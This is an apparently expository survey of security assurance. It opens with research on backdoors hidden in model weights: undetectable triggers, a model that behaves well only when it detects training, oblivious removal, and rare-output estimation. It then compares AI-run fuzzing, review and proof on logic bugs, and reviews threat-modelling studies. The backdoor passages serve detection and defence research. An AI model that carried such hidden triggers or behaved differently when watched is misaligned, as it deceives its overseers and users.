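In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study the case closest to the models people download. They take a trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some of the weights in its last layers, and hide it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors, tried on nine combinations of network and dataset, averaged 0.12 on a scale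 where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

The proof, which again relies on sparse PCA, compares the tampered classifier with a clean copy that has similar noise, not with the original. A buyer with the original file could immediately detect the tampering. An inspector without it could reject every noisy model, but would also reject harmless ones.

### Sabotage and accident

All of these backdoors have a malicious designer. An ordinary bug has nobody working to hide it, and training seems unlikely to produce a working signature check by chance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) similarly consider cryptographic obfuscation unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense, since reverse-engineering such models is still a research problem. They study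 backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. In that case, defenders would also have the full training record, which might be enough to expose the trigger.

Bogdanov and colleagues showed in 2026 that every honestly trained network in their class also contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient method can find these pairs. Even a well-funded defender will never uncover these latent flaws, but neither will attackers, unless they trained the model and planted a pair. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to worry about untrusted trainers, and a much weaker one to think that honestly trained models hide flaws that an attacker could use. Researchers have to measure experimentally how well inspectors do against cruder triggers, such as those planted by poisoning a language model's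 training data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around to zero at a limit such as 100, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose you want 7 + 5 but suspect that someone has tampered with that sum. You can pick a random number, such as 62, and have the program compute 7 + 62, which is 69, and 5 − 62, which wraps around to 43. The program then adds 69 and 43, which wraps around to 12, the right answer, without being given 7 + 5 as an input. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right about 61% of the time. If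 you repeat the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and take the majority answer, the chance of an error is only about 1%.

This defence needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model beyond good average accuracy, which the user can check, but it relies on the structure of the task. With addition, for example, the user can rebuild one answer from the answers to random questions. The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes/no rules such as shallow decision trees. Their proofs don't extend to recognising photographs or writing text, and they describe the work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

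An older defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and averages the answers. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a version of it, but warned that it works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's own changes. An attacker who knows about the defence can make the model give the same wrong answer for every nearby copy of an input.

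### Catching a trigger when it arrives

In a game defined by Christiano and colleagues, the defender must instead decide whether one particular input is a trigger. The attacker chooses a task and an original model for it. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker builds a tampered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the tampered model with its trigger, and must say which after inspecting the whole model.

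The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could pick it could make the honest and tampered models interchangeable, and the defender could not tell them apart. Real attackers do pick their own triggers, so this assumption favours the defender. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the opposite and let the attacker pick the input but not the task.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on random inputs, trains a fresh model on them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Because the tampering affects so few inputs, the random sample will probably miss it,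 and the fresh model will behave like the untampered one. The defender repeats this several times and takes a vote. If an efficient method can learn that type of model from examples, an efficient defence also exists.

Decision trees have an even faster defence, which uses white-box access. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no questions to an input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose the honest tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the tampering changes the answer for at most one input in a trillion. The honest and tampered trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both. Such inputs can be this rare only if the two paths together contain at least 40 questions, so at least one path has 20 or more. Fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes that deep in the honest tree. The defender can therefore reject any input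 that takes 20 or more questions to answer, and will rarely be wrong.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no such defence is possible for general Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that can express any computation. An attacker can hide a special case in a circuit so well that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing, even with both the full circuit and the trigger. Full access is therefore enough for decision trees, whose simple structure the defender understands, but not for circuits in general. Nobody has shown where ordinary trained networks fall between the two.

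### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A defender who can't find a trigger might still be able to estimate from the model's internals how likely a harmful output is, even one too rare to turn up in random testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers.

The researchers fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for what comes next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured from about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that budget, plain sampling would on average produce even the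 most common of these tokens less than once.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how much more common the search makes them. If one in every 100 inputs from the search produces the token, and the search makes those inputs ten million times more common than usual, the true probability is one in a billion. The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Its best version splits each set of values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are independent.

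Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that produces the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but you can easily estimate that output's probability at about one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

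These methods are still far from revealing a planted trigger. A 64-bit trigger is far rarer than any output in the experiment, and none of the test models had a planted trigger. Even in principle, if a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient estimator can reliably give a higher estimate for the tampered model than for a clean one, because that would distinguish the two.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. They scored each method without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, which used a formula fitted to the true probabilities that nobody would know in practice. They also added a method that works on the model's internal values and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones,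 much as nine successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-billion event.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer overestimates.

Other recent work moves beyond single tokens. According to Parulekar and Liu, Jones and colleagues (2025) use results from smaller tests to forecast how often rare behaviour will appear once a model is in wide use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies whole passages, using a method that repeatedly proposes edits to a generated text and accepts or rejects each one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's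 internal values to find unfinished texts that seem likely to lead to a harmful output, and take more of their samples from those. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling, for both small models and large modern ones.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 to within about 30%, using no more computing than about 5,700 samples would take. But these networks were untrained and had random weights. The researchers expect that extending the method to trained networks, or to networks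 chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the training history or to how the adversary chose the weights.

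## Experiments: testing, reading and proving compared on the same software

With ordinary software, researchers can try several methods on the same program and count what each one finds. In December 2026, one team had the same AI model use every method, which avoids the old problem that human testers differ widely in skill. A related project in October had applied proof to software that fuzzers had already tested.

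### Four methods on one function

The function below moves money between two bank accounts. Assume that amounts are never negative and that numbers can grow as large as necessary.

```
function transfer(from, to, amount):
    old_from = balance[from]
    old_to = balance[to]
    if amount > old_from:
        return REFUSED
    balance[from] = old_from - amount
    balance[to] = old_to + amount
    return DONE
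```

The flaw appears when both accounts are the same. Suppose a customer with a balance of 100 transfers 100 from an account to itself. The function stores 100 in both `old_from` and `old_to`, sets the balance to 0, and then overwrites it with 100 + 100, leaving the customer with 200.

Nothing crashes and the function returns `DONE` as usual, but the transfer changes the total amount of money in the bank, which a transfer must not do. A rule that a program must never break while it runs is called an invariant, and a flaw that makes the program break one is a logic bug.

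Fuzzing would trigger this flaw without detecting it. If the bank has 1,000 accounts and the fuzzer picks the sender and recipient at random, about one transfer in 1,000 has the same account on both sides. At 100,000 tests a second, the fuzzer produces that case about 100 times a second and reports nothing. Measuring code coverage doesn't help, since a transfer to the same account runs the same lines as any other successful transfer. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describe this weakness of coverage and suggest rewarding a fuzzer for reaching important values as well as new code. The tester would still need an oracle, such as a few lines that total all the balances before and after each call and stop the program if the totals differ. With that check, the same fuzzer would find the bug in a fraction of a second.

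A code reviewer reads the function and looks for assumptions its programmer made. The last two assignments work only if `from` and `to` are different accounts. A reviewer who thinks to check what happens when they are the same can work through an example in a minute, but may read the code without thinking of that case.

Symbolic execution runs the function with symbols instead of numbers, using F and T for the accounts and A for the amount. At the `if`, the run splits into one path where A is larger than F's balance and another where it isn't. As in white-box fuzzing, an equation solver then finds inputs for each path. If the tester has supplied the rule about totals, the solver can also look for values that break it, such as F = T = 7 and A = 1. Without the rule, the tool finds only that both paths end normally. Larger programs are harder to test this way because each decision can double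 the number of paths, so thirty independent decisions can produce about a billion.

In formal verification, someone writes the rule in a mathematical language and proves that the program keeps it, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. For `transfer`, the proof has two cases:

```
from ≠ to:   (old_from − amount) + (old_to + amount) = old_from + old_to
from = to:   the balance goes from old_from to old_from + amount
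```

The total stays the same in the first case but grows by `amount` in the second, so nobody can complete the proof, and the step that fails shows where the bug is. If the programmer adds a line that rejects transfers from an account to itself, the second case disappears and the proof holds for every account, balance and amount. An informal proof is the same argument written in ordinary prose. It takes less work, but no checker catches mistakes in the reasoning.

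### Twenty-one bugs, with and without a hint

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares AI versions of these methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), nine of the bugs came from SQLite, a database engine, eight from image-png, a PNG image library, and the other four from two data compression tools, three from zstd and one from Brotli. All 21 became public between 2016 and 2026.

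The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model the source code from before each fix, but not the fix itself. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After the run, a grader ran the old and fixed versions on these inputs and counted the bug as found if any input produced different results. The fixed version served as the test oracle, which is possible only for bugs that somebody has already found. Each method had three runs per bug and needed to succeed in only one.

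In the "informed" trials, the researchers also told the model which invariant the old version broke, while in the "blind" trials the model had to work out the invariants from the code.

| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 (the tool itself confirmed 2) | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

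The figure of 13 overstates what symbolic execution contributed. Pogorelec reports that the model found those bugs by reading the source code during the trial, and that the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Fuzzing did badly mainly because logic bugs rarely cause a crash. Without the rule, the fuzzer had no oracle and could have triggered a bug without detecting it, as happens with `transfer`. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method as fuzzing with checks written by the model. Even when the model knew the rule, this method found only one bug, so the missing oracle can't be the whole explanation. The model still had to turn the rule into a working check, and the fuzzer's inputs still had to reach the unusual case that broke the rule. Random bytes seldom make a valid database query, for instance.

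The score also depends on how well the model uses a fuzzer. Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mostly generated worthless random inputs when asked to fuzz its own code, while the later GPT-6 Astra generated structured inputs that exposed real bugs. People can also build better oracles by hand. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents a case study on flaws in site isolation, the browser barrier that keeps one website's data away from another's. A specialist who spent weeks on an oracle for SQLite might well do better than the fuzzing in Anthropic's experiment.

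All four methods had access to the source code, so the experiment did not directly compare white-box access with testing from outside. Fuzzing comes closest to an outside test, because it relies on what the program does with each input. It did poorly even with a capable model reading the code and directing it, which suggests that a tester without the source code would find very few bugs of this kind.

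### How much the rule helped

Telling the model the rule raised the score for informal proof from 8 to 21, and for code review from 11 to 20. The gain for proof is too large to attribute to chance. If the rule made no difference, each of the 13 extra bugs would have been as likely to be found only without it as only with it. Assuming the bugs are independent, the chance of finding all 13 only with the rule would then be 1 in 2¹³, or about one in 8,000. The scores without the rule, 11 for code review and 8 for proof, are too close to rank the two methods.

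When the model had the full source code but no rule to check it against, it missed about half the bugs by reading and more than half by proof. Source code shows what a program does, but readers often have to guess what it is supposed to do. Publishing a black-box component's code makes the component easier to examine, but may not be enough for reviewers to understand it. A project that writes down its invariants may help reviewers more than one that only publishes its code.

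This result is only suggestive, because the researchers derived the hints from known bugs. A reviewer who is told "a transfer must not change the total" knows which function to read and what to look for. A real project would have to supply a long list of invariants, most of which its code obeys, and that would narrow the search much less. A fairer test would give the model a complete list written by people who didn't know about the bugs.

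The set is also small, and 17 of its 21 bugs are in two projects. The bugs were public, so they might have been in the models' training data. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and according to Antipov, newer models recalled some of them. This makes it harder to judge how much the models improved. With code review and no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Recall could also have exaggerated the effect of the hints, if a rule prompted the model to recall a bug from its training data.

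Memorization doesn't explain everything, though. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the runs found 316 bugs outside the set, and that Anthropic is reporting 127 of these to developers because they were neither known nor fixed. The scores also leave out false alarms, since the model wasn't penalized for wrong inputs. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to check each report. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked developers who knew Rust to confirm a bug in its compiler before he filed it, and he still had a batch of candidates waiting.

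Reading code can miss a vulnerability when the code looks sound. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a check in a colour-handling library that is supposed to reject image profiles with the wrong number of colour channels. If a profile carries a wildcard value, the check approves it without counting. An attacker can then declare 13 channels where the library expects one, and the mismatch causes trouble only later, in a different function. An AI agent that read the code followed the usual path through it and called it secure. One remedy is to write the assumption that the two channel counts always match as an explicit check, so that a fuzzer can test it.

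AI can also propose such rules. In another project, Anthropic had an agent read functions in over 100 popular Python packages, infer what should always be true of their results, and test that on many inputs. One bug it found was in a random-number function in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, and the researchers traced it to an unstable calculation. The agent's guess about what the function should do served as the oracle, so a wrong guess would have produced a false alarm.

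Telling an AI to use proofs or fuzzing may do little to improve the new code it writes. Luu had GPT-6 Astra write software for IMAP, an email protocol, from the published standard, with 80 runs for each technique. Some techniques led to slightly more correct programs but cost more, and agents with no instructions about technique did about as well. Luu graded the programs with hidden tests, so a security flaw that no test covered would not have lowered the score.

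### An earlier test of proof: C compilers

Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about proof in 1993, and the best-known later test of it is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the comparison gave them an oracle without their having to work out the right answer.

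Over three years, researchers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages, even after about six years of processor time.

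This is strong evidence, because the researchers used the same tool on every compiler and were trying to break them all. But it comes from a single product, whose developers were experts in proof and probably unusually careful in other ways too. Proving the compiler correct also took a lot of work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software, puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

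Withheld source code makes this sort of random testing harder. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer who had tested the open-source compiler LLVM in a similar way describes trying it on a closed-source compiler from NVIDIA. A fuzzer that has found one bug tends to keep finding new ways to trigger it. With LLVM, the tester can fix the bug and carry on, but an outsider can't fix NVIDIA's compiler.

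### From fuzz tests to proofs

Until recently, proof took so much work that only a few projects used it. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as examples, and adds that even experts find such proofs slow and easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt, with the verification company Theorem, to make proof practical for more software. In a few weeks, Claude proved that 239 fuzzing entry points in 123 open-source libraries could not crash under stated conditions. An entry point is a small program that passes a fuzzer's input to one part of a library. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

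The researchers turned each fuzz test into a general statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A proof can, because it is an argument about the program's instructions that holds for any such input, just as the proof for `transfer` covers every amount at once.

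Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. People won't read that much proof, but they don't need to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a proof checker will reject any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if an AI makes up nonsense. People have to trust only the checker, which is a fairly small program. In this project it was the core of Rocq, a long-established proof tool.

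The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and some were logic bugs.

OSS-Fuzz had already removed the bugs that fuzzing finds easily, so almost any second method would have found something new. The hundreds of bugs therefore show that proof catches flaws fuzzing misses, but we can't use them to rank the two methods.

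The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or phones use as their main one. They rely on a mathematical model of Linux, a fixed amount of memory, and each program running as a single thread. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems from faulty hardware or from shared libraries loaded while a program runs. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove safe.

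Even under those conditions, the proofs cover only the stated rule. The original `transfer` function never crashes, so it would pass this kind of proof despite its bug, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the total.

### What a proof leaves out

Proving a stronger rule can still leave a serious flaw undetected. Suppose the bank fixes `transfer` and proves that it never changes the total. The function still doesn't check who is requesting the transfer, so anyone who can call it can empty someone else's account. The proof remains correct because moving money between accounts doesn't change the total.

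Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, made the general point a few weeks before Anthropic published its project. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such proofs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had asked an AI to describe one of Anthropic's software kits in a formal language, and a couple of short prompts had led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and praise this way of finding them, but they argue that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own specification and its own model of the program. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part.

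Testing can help to check the specification. In the October project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The proof alone could not show that this description was accurate. OpenNET reports that the researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and standard Python, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

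Verified code also depends on unverified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, written in the proof language Lean. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors. The fuzzer did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found a way to make the program fail that no specification had ruled out. The proof covered neither flaw, so an attacker could have exploited them even though the proof held.

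A proof about a design guarantees less than a proof about code, because programmers may not follow the design exactly. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example of each from Monad, a blockchain written in C++. For one feature, the company proved properties of a model of the design. This caught design problems but could miss places where the code departed from the model. For another feature, the company worked on a proof about the code itself, which exposed an operation whose result C++ leaves undefined and which an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

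How vendors describe these limits can matter as much to customers as the limits themselves. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software criticizes the company Cryspen over a bug in a low-level part of its verified cryptographic library that made the library give wrong results. Symbolic Software argues that it makes no difference to affected users whether the fault lay inside or outside the verified part, and complains that Cryspen announced the bug only through an entry in a public database. A week later, Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company was rewriting its documentation to state which code it verifies, against which specifications, and what it takes on trust.

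## Experiments: do diagrams help people find security flaws?

The bank's `transfer` function never checked who was asking to move the money. A reviewer can't tell from the function alone whether that is a flaw, because another component may already have checked. To find out, the reviewer has to know how the components fit together, which security engineers usually work out with a data flow diagram. The diagram shows a system's processes and data stores, the outside parties it deals with, and the data that passes between them. Lines called trust boundaries mark where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one.

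### A small web shop as a diagram

Suppose a shop runs three programs of its own. The website takes orders, the checkout takes payments, and the warehouse program prints packing lists. They share one data store, the orders database. The outside parties are the customer's browser and a payment company. An order for €200 passes through the system in eight steps, and each step is an arrow on the diagram:

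```
browser          → website           basket
website          → orders database   order 1042, €200, unpaid
website          → browser           payment form: order 1042, €200
browser          → checkout          payment form and card number
checkout         → payment company   charge €200 to this card
payment company  → checkout          payment accepted
checkout         → orders database   order 1042 is paid
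orders database  → warehouse         list of paid orders
```

A trust boundary surrounds the three programs and the database. Three arrows bring data in across it: the basket, the payment form and the payment company's reply. These inputs deserve the closest look because someone outside the shop decides what they contain.

Threat modellers go through a diagram like this part by part, often using Microsoft's STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Portland State University's *Threat Modeling* pairs each kind with the security property it violates. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, lists which parts of a diagram each kind of threat applies to.

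| Threat | Property it violates | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | Authentication | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering: changing data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation: denying an action afterwards | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Outside parties, processes |
| Information disclosure: seeing private data | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
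| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | Authorization | Processes |

Even for this tiny shop, the team has 49 combinations to consider: four for the two outside parties, 18 for the three programs, three for the database and 24 for the eight arrows.

The team starts with spoofing and asks whether somebody could pretend to be the payment company and report a payment that never happened. The checkout seems safe from this because it verifies the company's identity before it connects. The team then asks whether a customer could deny having placed an order, and notes that the website keeps a log. Finally, they ask whether an eavesdropper could read the card number on its way to the checkout, and note that the browser encrypts it.

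Tampering with the payment form is harder to dismiss. Encryption stops outsiders from changing the form, but the customer can change €200 to €2 on their own computer before sending it back. The team follows the altered form along the arrows. The checkout requests €2, the payment company accepts €2, the checkout marks order 1042 as paid, and the warehouse ships €200 worth of goods.

Each program does its own job correctly. The website calculates the right total, the checkout charges the amount on the form, and the warehouse ships what customers have paid for. Someone reading the checkout's code would see it take an amount from a form, but might assume that the form came straight from the website. The diagram shows that a check is missing, because no arrow carries the stored total from the orders database to the checkout, which therefore has nothing to compare the form with. The shop can fix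 the flaw by having the checkout read the stored total from the database and charge that amount.

### How much threat modellers miss

An example built to contain one flaw makes STRIDE look more effective than it is. Scandariato and colleagues measured how well 57 final-year master's students used STRIDE to find threats to a digital newspaper publishing system. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of three to five students each drew a diagram of the system, matched its parts to STRIDE's six kinds of threat, and used Microsoft's catalogue to look for specific threats. The average team reported 21 valid threats and five false ones, and missed 39.

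The teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. On average, 19% of the threats a team reported were wrong, and the team missed 64% of the threats it should have found. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. They did slightly worse, with 24% wrong and 69% missed.

Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 valid threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. All ten teams in those first two years had drawn their diagrams correctly, so bad drawing can't explain the threats they missed.

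The "missed" threats were entries in Microsoft's catalogue that applied to the system but that a team had not mentioned. Many might never have led to a usable attack, so a team that missed 64% of them did not necessarily miss 64% of the system's vulnerabilities. Changing the order of work doesn't seem to help much either. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) had 45 students go through a diagram either part by part or interaction by interaction, and found no significant difference in valid threats per hour or in the share of threats that were valid.

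No team in the newspaper study worked without a diagram, so the study can't show how much the diagrams helped. Its closest comparison came in the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that some form of login was in place. Afterwards, teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. They also knew the system better by then, and the researchers treat the change as a preliminary observation.

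### With and without a diagram

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, compared how 24 master's students in Hamburg worked with and without a data flow diagram. Each week, the students examined one of two similar open-source applications, both made up of small programs that call one another. They always had the source code and a short description, but each student had a diagram in only one of the two weeks.

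Students scored an average of 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it. If diagrams made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in 400 experiments (p = 0.0025). The students took about 35 minutes either way.

Students had to locate things such as the port a program uses, the other programs it connects to, and the program that handles authorization. They did not have to discover any vulnerabilities. The largest gain was in listing one program's outgoing connections, where the average score rose from 0.88 to 1.75 out of 2 with the diagram. The diagram showed these connections as arrows, so students didn't have to recognise several different Java techniques for making a connection in the code.

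A question about encryption came closer to a real security review. The right answer was that none of the listed connections used encryption, which no single line of code can prove. The average score rose from 0.83 to 1.33 out of 2 with the diagram, but this gain was not statistically significant by itself. Only the connections question had a gain that was.

Students also had to cite the code that supported each answer. Each item in the diagrams linked to the relevant lines, but the average score for evidence was 2.71 out of 9 with the diagram and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students who had the links, those who said they used them on at least four of the six questions scored more than four times as high as the rest.

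That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the students chose whether to use the links, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to use them. The researchers also used the links as their main answer key for the evidence, so a student who copied the right link would earn the point. Finding the right link would still be useful in a real review, since it takes the reader to the relevant code.

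Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, found no such benefit. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of threats, some real and some invented, and asked which were real. When students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts of a system in the order they occur, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a set of slides on this and related work, describes the two groups' results as statistically equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference.

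Both results can be true. In Hamburg, people without the diagram had to work from a large body of code and a short description. Mbaka's students already had one picture of the system, and a second probably repeated much of it. The tasks also differed. A diagram can show at a glance what a program connects to, but judging whether a threat is real often requires information that diagrams don't contain.

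An example comes from a smaller experiment by Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. In one of their invented threats, an attacker without an account adds code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Students were supposed to reject this threat because project owners can turn on rules that block such changes. Someone who has never heard of those rules won't learn about them by following the arrows in a data flow diagram.

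That experiment was a pilot with 41 students in four groups. Each student judged ten real and ten invented threats, and some groups also had a data flow diagram, advice from a language model, or both.

| Material besides the written descriptions | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
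| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The model's advice made students accept more threats, both real and invented. Students who had both the advice and a diagram accepted almost as many invented threats as real ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Students with a diagram recognised slightly fewer real threats than those without, but the result was borderline (p = 0.048), and Mbaka and Tuma do not consider the difference major. The groups had only about ten people each, and the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Mbaka's slides report a later experiment with four groups in which extra material again did not help.

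Tables may even present the information better than diagrams. In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi cite earlier experiments in which students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Unlike the web shop's team, nobody in these comparisons had to find threats that had not been listed for them, so the main argument for diagrams remains largely untested.

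### What professionals do with diagrams

Professionals bring knowledge that students lack. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues recorded seven automotive professionals as they analysed a phone app that updates vehicle software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and a team of four used an extended version in which people first mark the most important data and any existing protection on the diagram, then concentrate on threats to the important data.

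In up to six hours, the teams found 12 and 13 valid threats, and neither reported one that was clearly false. The team with the extended diagram found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found. The ordinary STRIDE team also listed 15 threats that were too vague to judge, such as "The phone can be hacked." With only two teams, the difference could just as well have come from the people as from the extra detail on the diagram.

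The choice of checklist also matters, because a team that works carefully through one may miss threats that another would have prompted it to consider. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three methods to one company's system for turning customers' emails into market reports, and each method produced different threats.

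Mbaka and Tuma describe interviews at four organisations whose staff agreed that threat modelling leads to more secure products. But these were the opinions of people who had invested time in the method, and the interviews did not compare their products with products built without it.

### Threat lists written by language models

A language model can go through all 49 of the web shop's combinations without fatigue. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tests the researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. It compares ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. Both tools worked from diagrams and descriptions of two applications whose makers had deliberately included vulnerabilities, 70 in all. An expert then checked how many of these each tool's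 threat list covered.

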